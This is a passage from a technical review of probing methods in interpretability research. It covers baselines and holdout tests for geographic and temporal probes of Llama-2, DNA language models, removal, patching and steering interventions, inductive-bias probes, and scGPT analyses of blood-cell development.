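For year of death, the entity vectors do better than Pythia-2.8B and about as well as Llama-2-7B. For coordinates, they match Pythia and score about 0.11 lower than Llama.

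Pythia and the entity vectors have nearly the same R² for places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can cancel out the benefit of many accurate readings. A study that reports only R² would therefore make the entity vectors look like a closer substitute for a language model than they are.

### How far the country alone gets you

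Gurnee and Tegmark raised a further objection to their own result. Llama-2 might represent only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country and no geometry. A probe could still predict latitude well by giving each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude. The map would then be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates in the fitting data.

A *group oracle* shows how high such a probe could score. It ignores the network and predicts the mean coordinates of each place's true country, calculated from the fitting data. The variation in latitude splits into two parts:

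$$\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2 = \sum_g n_g(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2 + \sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-\bar y_g)^2 ,$$

where $\bar y_g$ is the mean latitude of country $g$ and $n_g$ is the number of places in it. The oracle accounts for the variation between countries and none of the variation within them, so its R² is roughly the first part's share of the total.

Suppose three towns in one country lie at latitudes 58, 60 and 62, and three towns in another lie at 38, 40 and 42. Their squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 616, of which 16 comes from variation within countries, so the oracle, which predicts each country's mean latitude, has an R² of 0.97. A probe that reverses the order within each country, predicting 62, 60 and 58 for the northern towns and 42, 40 and 38 for the southern ones, has squared errors that add up to 64, so its R² is still 0.90.

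On the real data, Barenholtz found that the country oracle reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. An R² of 0.88 or 0.91 therefore doesn't show that a network represents anything finer than countries.

The correlation within countries is more informative. To calculate it, Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from both the readings and the true values, leaving only differences between places in the same country. Every representation does poorly on this measure. On the full set of places, Llama's correlations are 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe's are 0.06 and 0.05. Replacing each reading with the average for its country even raises Llama's R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93.

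But these low correlations partly reflect the way the probe was fitted. When 96% of the variation is between countries, fitting the rest does little to reduce ridge regression's error. Barenholtz also removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The R² fell to almost zero, as expected, but the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the word vectors could predict beyond country lowered them to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains a good deal of information about where places lie within a country that the standard probe doesn't bring out, and most of it is not linearly predictable from these word vectors.

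The same analysis is less useful for dates. An oracle that gives each person the mean year of death for their century has an R² of 1.00, but this is true almost by definition. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, while the standard deviation of the whole dataset is over 400 years. No representation orders people well within centuries (the correlations are 0.12 or less), which is unsurprising when even Llama's typical error is close to a century. An oracle can always reach an R² of 1 if the groups are small enough, so the groups need to be ones that a network might plausibly represent as categories, and countries fit that description much better than centuries do.

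### Holding out whole groups

Leaving entire countries out of the fitting data is a more direct test of the country explanation. If the activations contain only a separate direction for each country, the probe can't learn the weight for a missing country, and its readings for places there should be useless. If the activations contain latitude as a direction shared by all places, the readings should still be good.

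Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test and scored it with *proximity error*. A place's proximity error is the share of all places in the dataset whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. Random guessing gives 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, the error for a country's places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when that country was left out of the fitting data. For places in a left-out New York borough, it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is near chance. For historical figures from a left-out century, it barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.119. The probe tended to put left-out countries in the right direction relative to others, but in the wrong absolute position.

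Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the models represent space, and noted that the models could instead represent a hierarchy of categories. If a network had a direction for "Scandinavia", a probe trained only on Sweden and Denmark would still give a reasonable location for Norway.

Barenholtz made the test harder by holding out one continent at a time, and for historical figures, one of five consecutive periods.

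| Features | Places, random split | Places, continents held out | Year of death, random split | Year of death, periods held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The scores are R² values, and for places they measure predictions of latitude and longitude. With continents held out, every place score is below zero, which is worse than guessing the average location every time. The entity vectors score −0.03 and −0.68. For dates, the two language models stay slightly above zero, while the word and entity vectors do not.

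The poor longitude scores are weaker evidence against an internal map than they seem. The largest errors come from the Americas, where Llama's median error is 152 degrees. The probe tested there was trained on the other four continents, which lie mostly in the eastern hemisphere, so it had almost no western longitudes to learn from. Even a network that represented every place's exact position on a globe would fail this test, because longitude is an angle around the globe's axis, and a weighted sum that fits the eastern half gives badly wrong values for the western half.

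Latitude doesn't have this problem, because it rises steadily from south to north, so a linear probe fitted on some continents should work on the others. Llama's drop in R² from 0.89 to −0.22 is therefore evidence against a single latitude direction that a probe can use everywhere. The probe may still put places within a held-out continent in roughly the right order and get only the offset wrong, as Gurnee and Tegmark saw with countries. A wrong order and a wrong offset both lower R². Correlations within each held-out continent would distinguish them, but Barenholtz reports only R² and median errors.

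The period holdouts also test both interpolation and extrapolation. For the three middle periods, the fitting data include both earlier and later deaths, and Llama's median errors are between 97 and 133 years, compared with 101 under a random split. The earliest and latest periods lie outside the range of the fitting data, and their median errors are 509 and 337 years.

Holdouts can also change which method looks best. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates. Models that received the coordinates as text were best at reproducing descriptions of locations from the training data, but models that received a continuous numerical encoding did better in districts left out of training. A random split would have favoured text coordinates,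 the method that memorises.

### What the language model still adds

Barenholtz claims only that accurate probes and success on new items are not enough to show that language models have world models, not that the models lack them. The data also contain a good case for the language model.

Llama-2-7B is much more precise than any of the baselines. Half of its readings are within 758 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the entity vectors.

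The entity vectors also have an unfair advantage. They are already matched to the right Wikipedia article for each name, while Llama receives only the name and has to identify the place from it. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz treats them as proof that fixed associations *can* support such readings, not as a fair comparison with Llama. Averaged word vectors don't have the names matched for them, and Llama's R² on coordinates for the same places is 0.24 to 0.41 higher than theirs, depending on the word vectors and the coordinate.

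Averaging Llama's input vectors over all the tokens of a name gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as the word vectors. Combining the tokens of names that Llama's vocabulary splits therefore doesn't explain its lead by itself, and the rest of its R² of 0.88 comes from the processing in its layers.

Llama-2-7B was also the largest model in the comparison. It dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, so larger models might do better within countries or on missing continents, but the baseline doesn't show whether they would.

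Probing for place supports two of the four claims that a probe's score might justify. Coordinates can be decoded from Llama-2, and they are considerably easier to decode from its layers than from its input. The claim that Llama computes latitude and longitude as variables has much less support, because a network that sorted places into countries, and only roughly ordered them within each country, would produce similar scores. "Statistics" and "a map" may also be compatible explanations, although much of this debate treats them as rivals. A probe can recover a rough map from the word vectors, which contain only statistics.

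### The same question for DNA

In genomics, the simplest baseline is the sequence itself. A *one-hot* encoding represents each base (A, C, G or T) by three zeros and a one, whose position identifies the base. It contains the whole sequence but no learned patterns.

*Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics* (Tang, Somia and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Genome Biology*, compared this encoding with the frozen activations of four DNA language models: Nucleotide Transformer, DNABERT2, HyenaDNA and a version of GPN that the team itself trained on the human genome. The team then trained nearly identical convolutional networks, which detect short patterns anywhere in a sequence, on each set of features. The networks for the language models had an extra layer to handle the larger input.

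The six tasks concerned gene regulation in particular cell types. One was to predict how strongly a stretch of 230 bases switches on a gene, using 139,984 measured sequences for a liver cell line (HepG2) and 226,253 for a blood cell line (K562). Others concerned where proteins bind to DNA or RNA, and how cells cut and join RNA. On most tasks, the one-hot sequences did as well as the language models' activations or slightly better. The exception was GPN, whose activations sometimes did better than the one-hot sequences.

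One test was to predict how single mutations change the activity of four regulatory sequences. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured effects.

| Source of the predictions | HepG2 (mean of three sequences) | K562 (one sequence) |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer alone, multispecies version | 0.112 | 0.135 |
| Convolutional network on Nucleotide Transformer | 0.185 | 0.198 |
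| Convolutional network on GPN | 0.332 | 0.437 |
| Convolutional network on one-hot sequences | 0.324 | 0.365 |
| Larger network on one-hot sequences | 0.485 | 0.601 |
| Convolutional network on Sei | 0.579 | 0.701 |

GPN beats the ordinary convolutional network trained on one-hot sequences, but a larger network trained on the same sequences easily beats GPN. With only the weaker baseline, GPN would seem to have learned something useful. Sei has the best scores, but it is not a language model. Its developers trained it on 21,907 sets of laboratory measurements of how cells package and regulate DNA, so it learned from labels close to the ones in this test.

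Tang and colleagues also tried an even simpler baseline, the frequencies of the 16 possible pairs of neighbouring bases. These frequencies predicted where proteins bind to DNA about as well as the single vector that Nucleotide Transformer produces to summarise a sequence, except for one protein, CTCF. The summary vector was slightly better at predicting binding to RNA. Similarly, for the bacterial tree in Evo 2, counts of short DNA words predicted most of the variation in the ten coordinates.

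The study shows that training on whole genomes didn't make these targets much easier to predict given a hundred thousand labelled sequences. It doesn't show that the language models lost information about regulation, because the convolutional networks could still learn the relevant patterns from the full activations, much as they did from the raw sequence. A good representation should help more when there are fewer labels. On the smallest dataset, with about 11,000 sequences, GPN beat the one-hot encoding, though only slightly, and the other three models did not.

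Most of the tasks used random splits, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour networks trained on raw sequences, which can pick up patterns shared by related sequences on both sides of the split. The RNA splicing task is a useful check because its test set consists of whole chromosomes excluded from the fitting data, and one-hot sequences mostly did better there too. The results may not extend to other targets or to other models, such as Evo 2, which the study did not include. Regulatory DNA in humans is sparse, and its function varies between cell types, which a model trained only on sequences cannot observe.

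### What to report

A probing study should report the score of the best simple baseline next to the network's, using the same items and the same decoder. It should also report the network's gain over that baseline overall, within groups, and on held-out groups. For latitude in Llama-2-7B, the gain over Word2Vec is 0.34 in R² on a random split and 0.27 in the correlation within countries. With continents held out, both models score below zero, so calling the difference a gain would be misleading.

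Estimates of the gain's uncertainty should also account for related items. Barenholtz calculated intervals by resampling whole countries or centuries instead of single places or people, because places in the same country or people from the same century aren't independent observations. Llama's lead over GloVe was still clearly above zero.

An even better test uses items for which the baseline and the network should give different answers. Barenholtz suggests places that aren't where their names would lead one to expect. An average of word vectors would put Moscow, Idaho, somewhere between Russia and the American West, while a probe of a network that had identified the right town should put it in Idaho.

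## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

Even if latitude is much easier to decode from a network's layers than from any simple baseline, the network may never use it. Similarly, the memory of the critics' video game records when the player presses each button. Tired players react late, so the memory can show that the player is tired, but the program never computes tiredness.

Researchers can test whether the network uses the quantity by removing it from the activations, replacing it with its value from another input, or pushing the activations towards a higher or lower value of it.

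### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, made a network "forget" a property and measured how its predictions changed. The removal starts with a linear probe. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h-(h^\top\hat w)\,\hat w$$

is the activation vector without its component along $\hat w$, and the probe has nothing left to read. A different probe may still succeed, so the researchers fit a new one to $h'$, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. This is *iterative nullspace projection*. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations. Deleting many directions can do damage whatever they encode, so the control is to delete the same number of random directions.

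Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT, using properties such as part of speech. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for BERT's word predictions.

If the removal succeeds but the output barely changes, the network doesn't need the property at that layer in a form that a linear probe can read. It may still use a nonlinear form, or an earlier layer may already have passed the information to another token. A large change doesn't prove that the network uses the property, because the removal also deletes whatever correlates with it. For example, erasing every trace of tiredness from the game's memory would also erase the timing of the button presses, so the game would malfunction even though it never computes tiredness.

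### Refitting the probe

Many studies use a shorter version of this test that deletes only the first probe's direction. Jiang argues that this version can't show whether a network needs the target, because the target remains in the activations. Suppose the activations store a yes-or-no target $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy gives $(0,y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. The network's performance collapses if the next layer reads the first copy and doesn't change if it reads the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs $y$.

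Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks of five designs: a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) and two newer designs that also carry a running state (Mamba and Mamba-2). Each network learned one of three tasks. The tasks were to determine whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (*parity*), which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of moves (*permutation*), and the current nesting depth (*brackets*). Jiang trained four networks for each combination of design and task, 60 in total.

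After one direction was deleted, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of the 60 cases. The deletion reduced the transformer's performance on brackets by close to a third, but reduced the networks' performance on parity and permutation by at most 4.9%. These figures don't show that the networks need depth but not parity, because the refitted probes show that the deletion had removed neither.

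The preprint's appendix gives much larger drops for single directions, including 19% and 32% on parity, and these are hard to reconcile with the main text. The refitting result doesn't depend on them.

Jiang then removed up to 100 of the 128 directions by iterative nullspace projection. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that the networks lost, averaged over four runs.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy afterwards (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
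|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Permutation, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

On parity, the networks lose almost nothing from deleting random directions, even when these make up more than half of the layer, but most of them fail after deletion of the probes' directions. On brackets, deleting 100 random directions is already destructive, so the comparison is clearer with 32. The transformer then loses 0.83 from deleting the probes' directions and 0.04 from deleting random ones.

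Jiang's conclusion that the networks depend on the representations that the probes read is too strong for some rows of the table, by the same reasoning that ruled out the single deletion. After the removal, a new probe still reads parity from the LSTM 86% of the time. Much of the information therefore survived, and the drop in performance may only show that the network is sensitive to the deleted directions. The Mamba-2 results are the best evidence for the conclusion, because the new probes' accuracy fell almost to chance and the networks failed.

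Larger networks store the target even more redundantly. Fine-tuned versions of two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their performance on parity when up to 256 of 768 directions were removed, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random directions. But across both models and two tasks, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit. For the same reason, deleting Goodfire's ten coordinates from Evo 2 would test whether the model needs relatedness only if a refitted probe could no longer find relatedness in the remaining dimensions.

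A probe may also find a direction along which the activations barely vary. In the pretrained Mamba, activations varied no more along the parity direction than along a random one. Deleting the parity direction lowered performance by 0.02%, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it, because the deletion barely changed the activations. Jiang therefore compares each direction's variance with that of random directions before interpreting a small drop.

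The result also depends on which layer is tested. On brackets, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at layer 23, but deleting its direction there lowered the model's performance by only 0.7 percentage points. The same test at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points. Testing only the layer with the most accurate probe would have missed this effect.

### Swapping activations between inputs

A deletion can leave the network with activations that no real input produces. Swapping avoids some of this problem by taking the replacement from another input. Researchers run the network on inputs A and B, which have different values of the target, then run B again with the activations from A copied in at one layer and position. If $\ell$ is the network's score for A's correct answer, the share of the difference that the swap recovers is

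$$r=\frac{\ell_{\text{swapped}}-\ell_B}{\ell_A-\ell_B}.$$

A value of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that the network scores the answer as it would for A.

Jiang swapped activations between two inputs in Mamba-130M, at the second-to-last layer and the position where the network gives its answer. The swap recovered 97.5% of the difference in output on parity and 98.4% on brackets, although the activations at every other position were left unchanged. The same swap at the last layer recovers 100% automatically because only the output step follows it, so that result only confirms that the procedure works.

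Copying a whole vector transfers everything in it, not just the target. To test the target alone, researchers can swap only the part that lies in the probe's directions:

$$h'_B = h_B + P(h_A-h_B),$$

where $P$ projects onto those directions. The matching control swaps the same number of random directions and scales the change to the same size. A second control takes the replacement from an input with the *same* target value, which should leave the answer unchanged. If swapping the probe's directions has no effect, the network may not use them, but it may also have read the information at an earlier layer or from another position.

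Mehrafarin and Konstas used whole-vector swaps to label activations from a model's written-out reasoning as "recovering" or "failed", depending on whether the copied vector led the model to the right answer. On average, 17% of the vectors did so in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe that predicts this label therefore reads something tied to the output, but it doesn't identify what in the vector produced the answer.

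### Adding a direction

Researchers can also push the activations along a chosen direction $v$ and check whether the output shifts as predicted:

$$h'=h+\alpha v .$$

*Steering* adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the probe's direction to the network's activations to test whether the output changes as expected. In Othello-GPT, for example, steering changed the predicted moves to match an edited board. The usual control is a random direction of the same length. A convincing effect is larger than the control's, grows with $\alpha$, and reverses when $\alpha$ is negative.

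The probe's weights can be the wrong choice for $v$. Suppose $h_1=y+n$ and $h_2=n$, where $y$ is the target and $n$ is something unrelated, such as sentence length. The probe $h_1-h_2$, with direction $(1,-1)$, reads $y$ perfectly. But when $y$ rises by 1 in real inputs, the activations move by $(1,0)$. Adding $(1,-1)$ raises $y$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1, so any change in the output could come from either. Using the difference between the average activations for high and low values of the target as $v$ avoids this problem if $n$ has the same average in both groups. If steering has no effect, the cause may be a badly chosen direction, too small a change to the activations, or steering at too late a layer.

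Mehrafarin and Konstas used averages instead of probe weights for this reason. For each question, they averaged the vectors that had led to the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They then rotated the last vector of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction, keeping its length.

| Condition (mean accuracy over 25 tasks) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
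| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written-out reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation towards the average of its failed vectors | 9% | 16% |
| Rotation towards the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The rotated vector controls the answer, but the researchers needed the answer key to sort the vectors. On a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, the successful vectors are the ones that make the model answer "yes", so their average may just contain the answer. That would explain why the average direction for a task failed, because an answer to one question wouldn't help with another. But it may not be the whole explanation, since the rotated model still wrote out short intermediate steps when a question needed calculation.

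### Backup pathways and dormant ones

A network can hold several copies of the same information, any one of which is enough to produce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination*. It cites work by McGrath and colleagues on the "hydra effect", in which deleting one component changes little because others compensate.

Refitting a probe detects a second copy of the information in the same vector, but not a copy at another token or on a route around the layer. Suppose two attention heads each copy the information that the subject is plural to the verb's position. Deleting either head alone has no effect, so researchers must delete both to see that the network uses the information. They can't try every combination of components, since 100 components already make 4,950 pairs.

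In one of Jiang's Mamba runs on parity, removing 23 directions from the last of four layers brought a new probe down to 0.514, almost chance, yet the network solved the task as well as before. Because this was the last layer, no other route to the output remained. Networks of this kind normally rescale the final vector before a linear output step, so parity might have survived in the vector's length, which the rescaling can use but a linear probe can't read. An error in that run is also possible.

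Swapping part of a vector can fail in the opposite way, by changing the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Makelov and colleagues for this effect. It can happen in a network with only three activations. Let the input $x$ be 1 or −1, let the activations be $h=(x,0,x)$, and let the output be $2h_2+h_3$. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always 0, so the output, $x$, comes entirely from $h_3$.

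Swapping the component along the direction $(1,1,0)$ from the input 1 into a run with the input −1 changes the activations from $(-1,0,-1)$ to $(0,1,-1)$ and the output from −1 to 1, even though the network doesn't read $x$ from this direction. The two inputs differ along it only because of $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, but the swap moves part of that difference into $h_2$, which is normally inactive. Swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone shows the problem, because neither swap changes the output. Another warning sign is that $h_2=1$ never occurs with real inputs. A random direction wouldn't expose the problem, because most wouldn't combine the two activations in this way.

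### Testing how a network learns something new

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use a structure, without having to choose a layer or direction to examine. They point out that when a probe can read many quantities from the same activations, its success doesn't identify the one the network uses. They instead trained networks further on small new tasks and examined how the networks generalised. They call this method an inductive bias probe, because a learning system's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some patterns over others when several fit the data.

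Their simplest example is an agent that starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The input is a list of moves: left, right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers assigned a random 0 or 1 to each position, trained the network further on a few examples, and repeated this with many random assignments. A network that has learned to process inputs in terms of position should give the same answer for those two lists every time, and should often give different answers for lists that end at different positions. They did the same for Othello, with boards in place of positions.

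In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. "Same" measures whether inputs with the same position or board get the same answer, and "different" measures whether inputs with different positions or boards get different answers.

| Network | Line: same / different | Othello: same / different |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, new tasks only | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer, first trained to predict moves | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
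| LSTM, new tasks only | 0.46 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| LSTM, first trained to predict moves | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |

Vafa and colleagues found that learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. The networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When a network was trained to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one.

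This is compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT. Those experiments compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. They show that the network uses enough of the board to find legal moves, but not that it would rely on the complete board when learning something else.

#### Orbits without Newton

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

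In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of these quantities, trained the network further on each, and compared it with an "oracle" that received the quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

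They also trained it to predict the force between planet and sun, $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fits its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate rules of thumb for different tasks and data.

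The comparison with the oracle is less fair than it seems, though, because the oracle was given the planet's mass, while the network had to predict a force proportional to that mass from positions that barely depend on it. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the mass would show only in the sun's slight wobble. Jupiter moves our sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), while the network received positions rounded to steps of about 0.014 units. Predicting acceleration, which doesn't depend on the planet's mass, would be a better test. The missing mass doesn't explain why a formula would ignore distance, but it could account for some of the poor results.

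#### A follow-up with shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the way the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 tokens, and neighbouring tokens had unrelated vectors at the start of training. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker" for learning gravity. But the network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have been able to use coordinates in some form.

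Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on a simpler problem, one planet orbiting a fixed sun, with coordinates given as continuous numbers. They added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
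| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the network given two positions Newtonian, because it computes forces, and the one given 100 Keplerian, because it fits an ellipse to the whole path. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions.

These scores show what a probe can decode, not what the networks use. The high score for force is also less surprising than it sounds. For a small time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

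$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2 a_t ,$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Rearranging gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions. Any layer that holds the two visible positions and the network's prediction in linear form therefore lets a linear probe read the force, even if the network never computed it as a step towards the prediction. To test the Newtonian description, researchers could increase the decoded acceleration at a layer *before* the next position becomes decodable, and check whether the predicted position moves by $(\Delta t)^2$ times the increase.

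## Transfer to models of cells and proteins

Researchers have begun to use the procedure from Goodfire's Evo 2 study on models of other biological data. The targets for cell models come mostly from diagrams and databases that experts have compiled, while those for protein models come from measured three-dimensional structures.

### Models of single cells

Nearly all the cells in a body have the same DNA, but different types of cell use different genes. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes in one cell, which gives the cell's *expression profile*.

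scGPT and Geneformer are transformers that learned from millions of such profiles. Their tokens stand for genes instead of words, and training hides part of a profile for the network to predict from the rest. A cell's type and stage of development affect many genes at once, so tracking them should improve the predictions.

### Blood-cell development in scGPT

Blood cells develop from stem cells through intermediate stages, along branches that lead to red cells, T cells and other mature types. Kendiukhov (2026) looked for this process in scGPT in a March preprint, *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*. The target was the number of developmental steps between two cell types in an ontology, an expert-drawn diagram of the stages. Kendiukhov averaged the cells that shared a donor, tissue and type, which gave 298 averages for the main analysis.

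This target came out of a broad search. Two AI agents, one running analyses and the other criticising them, tried dozens of combinations of biological target, features and geometric method. To count as a success, a candidate had to pass several preset gates:

- a correlation of at least 0.20 between predicted and true distances, on random holdouts, held-out donors and held-out branches
- a p-value of at most 0.001 in a blocked permutation test
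- a "trustworthiness" of at least 0.80, which measures how well a low-dimensional map keeps near neighbours together

Trustworthiness doesn't involve the ontology at all, so a high value isn't evidence about development.

Blood-cell development was the first candidate to pass every gate. A paired "null branch", which used the same pipeline with a different biological target, failed. This single failure is weak evidence that the pipeline doesn't produce positive results by itself, though Kendiukhov takes it as confirmation. A pipeline that passed 30% of meaningless targets would still reject a given one 70% of the time. Repeating the whole search with shuffled ontologies would measure the false-positive rate.

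Kendiukhov also reports success with a second target, communication between cells, but that result is less convincing. On an external dataset, the first version of the method correlated with the target at 0.909 but did worse than two principal components. Kendiukhov then revised the method repeatedly and scored the revisions on external data. The last version reached 0.983, only 0.006 above the principal components. No version was fitted to the external data, but choosing among them by their external scores inflates the final score.

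### What the adaptor learned from the ontology

Kendiukhov did not fit the readout to scGPT's activations. The method takes a cell's expression of 1,200 genes, multiplies it by fixed matrices from scGPT's attention heads, and passes the result to a small trained map, the *adaptor*, which produces ten coordinates. If $x$ is the expression profile, $F$ combines the fixed matrices, and $W$ and $b$ belong to the adaptor, the coordinates are

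$$z = W(Fx-b) = (WF)\,x - Wb .$$

Each coordinate is therefore a weighted sum of gene expression plus a constant. If $F$ preserves all the information in $x$, the adaptor can produce any ten weighted sums, and scGPT's weights only influence which ones it tends to learn.

The adaptor was trained to match the ontology's distances, with the same kind of loss as Goodfire's map. A plot in which stem cells sit near the start of several branches is therefore partly a product of that training, so the evidence has to come from held-out data.

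| Data | Trustworthiness | Random holdout | Held-out donors | Held-out branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main panel | 0.979 | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.382 |
| Other cells from the same atlas | 0.985 | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.453 |
| Separate lung panel | 0.617 | 0.236 | 0.687 | 0.058 |

The last three columns give rank correlations between predicted and true distances. Holding out donors makes almost no difference on the main panel, probably because other donors supply the same cell types. Holding out a branch lowers the correlation, as holding out whole clades did for Goodfire's map. The lung panel has the highest donor score in the table, 0.687, but it failed both because its branch score is close to zero and because its trustworthiness is below the 0.80 gate.

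In another test, Kendiukhov froze the adaptor and applied it to 165 averages from seven other cohorts. The correlation was 0.500. This result is good evidence that the map works on new datasets, but not evidence about whether it works on new branches.

The study lacks a control in which an adaptor with the same loss is fitted directly to gene expression, or to random matrices in place of scGPT's. Kendiukhov tested the attention heads one at a time and highlighted a head in layer 2, whose distances correlated with the ontology at 0.634 after correction for donor and tissue. But the five best heads came from layers 0, 2 and 6 and all scored between 0.610 and 0.636. Since matrices from such different parts of the network work about equally well, random ones might too, and this is worth testing.

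Kendiukhov also moved stem cells along directions in the ten coordinates and found that they shifted towards red-cell and myeloid stages. These edits change the adaptor's coordinates, not scGPT's activations, so they don't test whether scGPT uses the geometry.

### Comparison with established methods

Kendiukhov presents the operator and adaptor as a working tool and compares them with methods biologists already use. One task was to estimate *pseudotime*, a cell's position along the path of development, and compare it with the cell's depth in the ontology. The adaptor in the table is the version that did best on this task.

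| Task and measure | scGPT operator and adaptor | Best established method or baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudotime (absolute rank correlation) | 0.439 | 0.331 (Palantir) |
| CD4 and CD8 T cells (AUC) | 0.867 | 0.849 (scVI) |
| Monocytes and macrophages (AUC) | 0.951 | 0.947 (Scanpy-DPT) |
| Branch (balanced accuracy) | 0.828 | 0.826 (raw expression) |
| Branch (macro-F1) | 0.584 | 0.621 (Palantir) |
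| Stage (balanced accuracy) | 0.552 | 0.567 (raw expression) |
| Stage (macro-F1) | 0.216 | 0.242 (Palantir) |
| Clusters found without labels (adjusted Rand index) | 0.330 | 0.393 (raw expression) |

Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 give each class equal weight, so common cell types don't dominate the score. The adjusted Rand index measures how well clusters match the known branches, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

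The clearest lead is in pseudotime, but the comparison favors the winning adaptor, which was trained on the ontology's distances and on stage labels for 6,925 individual cells, then tested for agreement with the same ontology. Palantir estimates pseudotime without either. An adaptor that Kendiukhov fitted to the averages, using distances but no stage labels, scored only 0.235, below every other method, including raw expression (0.266). The geometry from the original discovery was therefore not enough to produce the lead, which depended on the extra training.

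Taking absolute values also inflates every method's score, since even random orderings then score above zero on average. Without absolute values, the winning adaptor's average correlation is 0.249, and it orders the cells in the right direction in 71% of cases. Kendiukhov reports very small p-values over 88 splits of the data but acknowledges that these splits reuse the same 15 test donors.

In a comparison more relevant to what scGPT learned, Kendiukhov trained one neural network on scGPT's embeddings and a smaller one on raw expression. The smaller network did better on seven of eight classification measures, though some of the differences were tiny. On these tasks, then, cell types were not generally easier to decode from scGPT's embeddings than from its input.

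### Do attention weights reveal gene regulation?

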